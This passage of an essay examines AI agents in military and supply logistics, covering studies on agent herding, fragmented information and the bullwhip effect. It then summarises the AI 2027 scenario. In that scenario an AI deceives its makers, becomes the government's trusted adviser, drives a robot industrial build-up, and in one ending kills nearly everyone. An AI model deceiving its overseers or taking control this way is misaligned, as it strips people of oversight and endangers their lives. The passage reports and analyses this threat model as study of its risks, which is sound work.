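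Another weakness of separate agents is that they may all make the same choice if they run on the same model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with nine jobs waiting and two places to do them, one with room for six and the other with room for two. In all 24 trials where the agents saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so only six jobs got done. A central controller could have completed eight. If each agent had instead chosen the smaller place at random 22 per cent of the time, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average, recovering most of the loss without a controller. Military agents that all receive the same warning about a port could crowd into the next port in the same way.

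### How far the simulations carry over

In these experiments, the coordinator received every request directly, nobody lied to it, and no enemy attacked it. The researchers could also calculate the best possible result because they had given every job a value. A wartime coordinator would receive late and padded reports, and people would disagree about what each job was worth. It might also lose contact halfway through, which none of the experiments tested.

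The clinic test suggests that a central coordinator does worse when information arrives in pieces. The coordinator, running Claude Sonnet 5, succeeded 89 per cent of the time when each urgent patient's facts arrived in one call, but 60 per cent when the same sort of facts arrived over several calls, even though it still received all of them. It still did better than the separate agents, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time. But a war would scatter information far more widely than the clinic's morning of calls did.

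Studies of AI agents in supply chains use the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. A small rise in sales can make each of them order extra to rebuild stocks, so the factory sees a huge jump in demand. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) finds that AI agents reproduce it because they look only a short way ahead, though they decide more steadily than people do. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that the agents' orders can vary from run to run even when demand and stocks are identical, which would give a military supply officer good reason to check them.

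The Defense Logistics Agency's bots mostly follow fixed procedures and don't bargain with each other, so these studies have little bearing on them. The studies are more relevant to Transportation Command, which used a Palantir product for directing groups of AI agents during the war. The exact percentages won't apply to military logistics, but the causes of failure probably will, because an unread message or a problem nobody owns does the same harm whether computing time or jet fuel is short.

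### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, imagines AI that directs industry itself. OpenBrain, an American company, automates its own research and soon has systems far more capable than people. China steals one of its models and stays only a few months behind. When evidence emerges that OpenBrain's latest system is deceiving its makers, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using it. The scenario then divides into two endings.

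In the first, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China. The AI and its successor become the government's most trusted advisers, and they recommend a rapid military and industrial build-up. The government creates special economic zones where the AIs can build factories with little regulation, and China does the same with its own AI. The build-up is modelled on the Second World War, when car plants switched to making aircraft and tanks, but superintelligent managers make the change much faster. Cameras and earpieces let the AI talk an unskilled worker through a skilled job. The factories make robots, which build more factories. The two countries' AIs eventually agree on a treaty that serves neither country, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way.

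In the other ending, the committee slows down and builds a system it can check. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain much of the computing power of the other American AI companies. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world, which raises the danger that someone will seize power.

The speed of the build-up is the hardest part to believe. Some weapon parts take years to produce, and even a brilliant manager has to wait for a furnace to be built and a mine to open. The scenario's explanation is that superintelligent designers would find ways around many of these delays, and nobody can show that they wouldn't. The way people give up control is easier to believe. In the first ending, the AI's advice works, and each government approves the next step because its rival is probably about to take it, without any official handing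 the economy to a machine.

While the build-up depends on human labor, workers can refuse instructions by taking out their earpieces, and if enough of them did so, a factory could stop. Each robot the factory makes reduces the number of workers whose refusal would matter.
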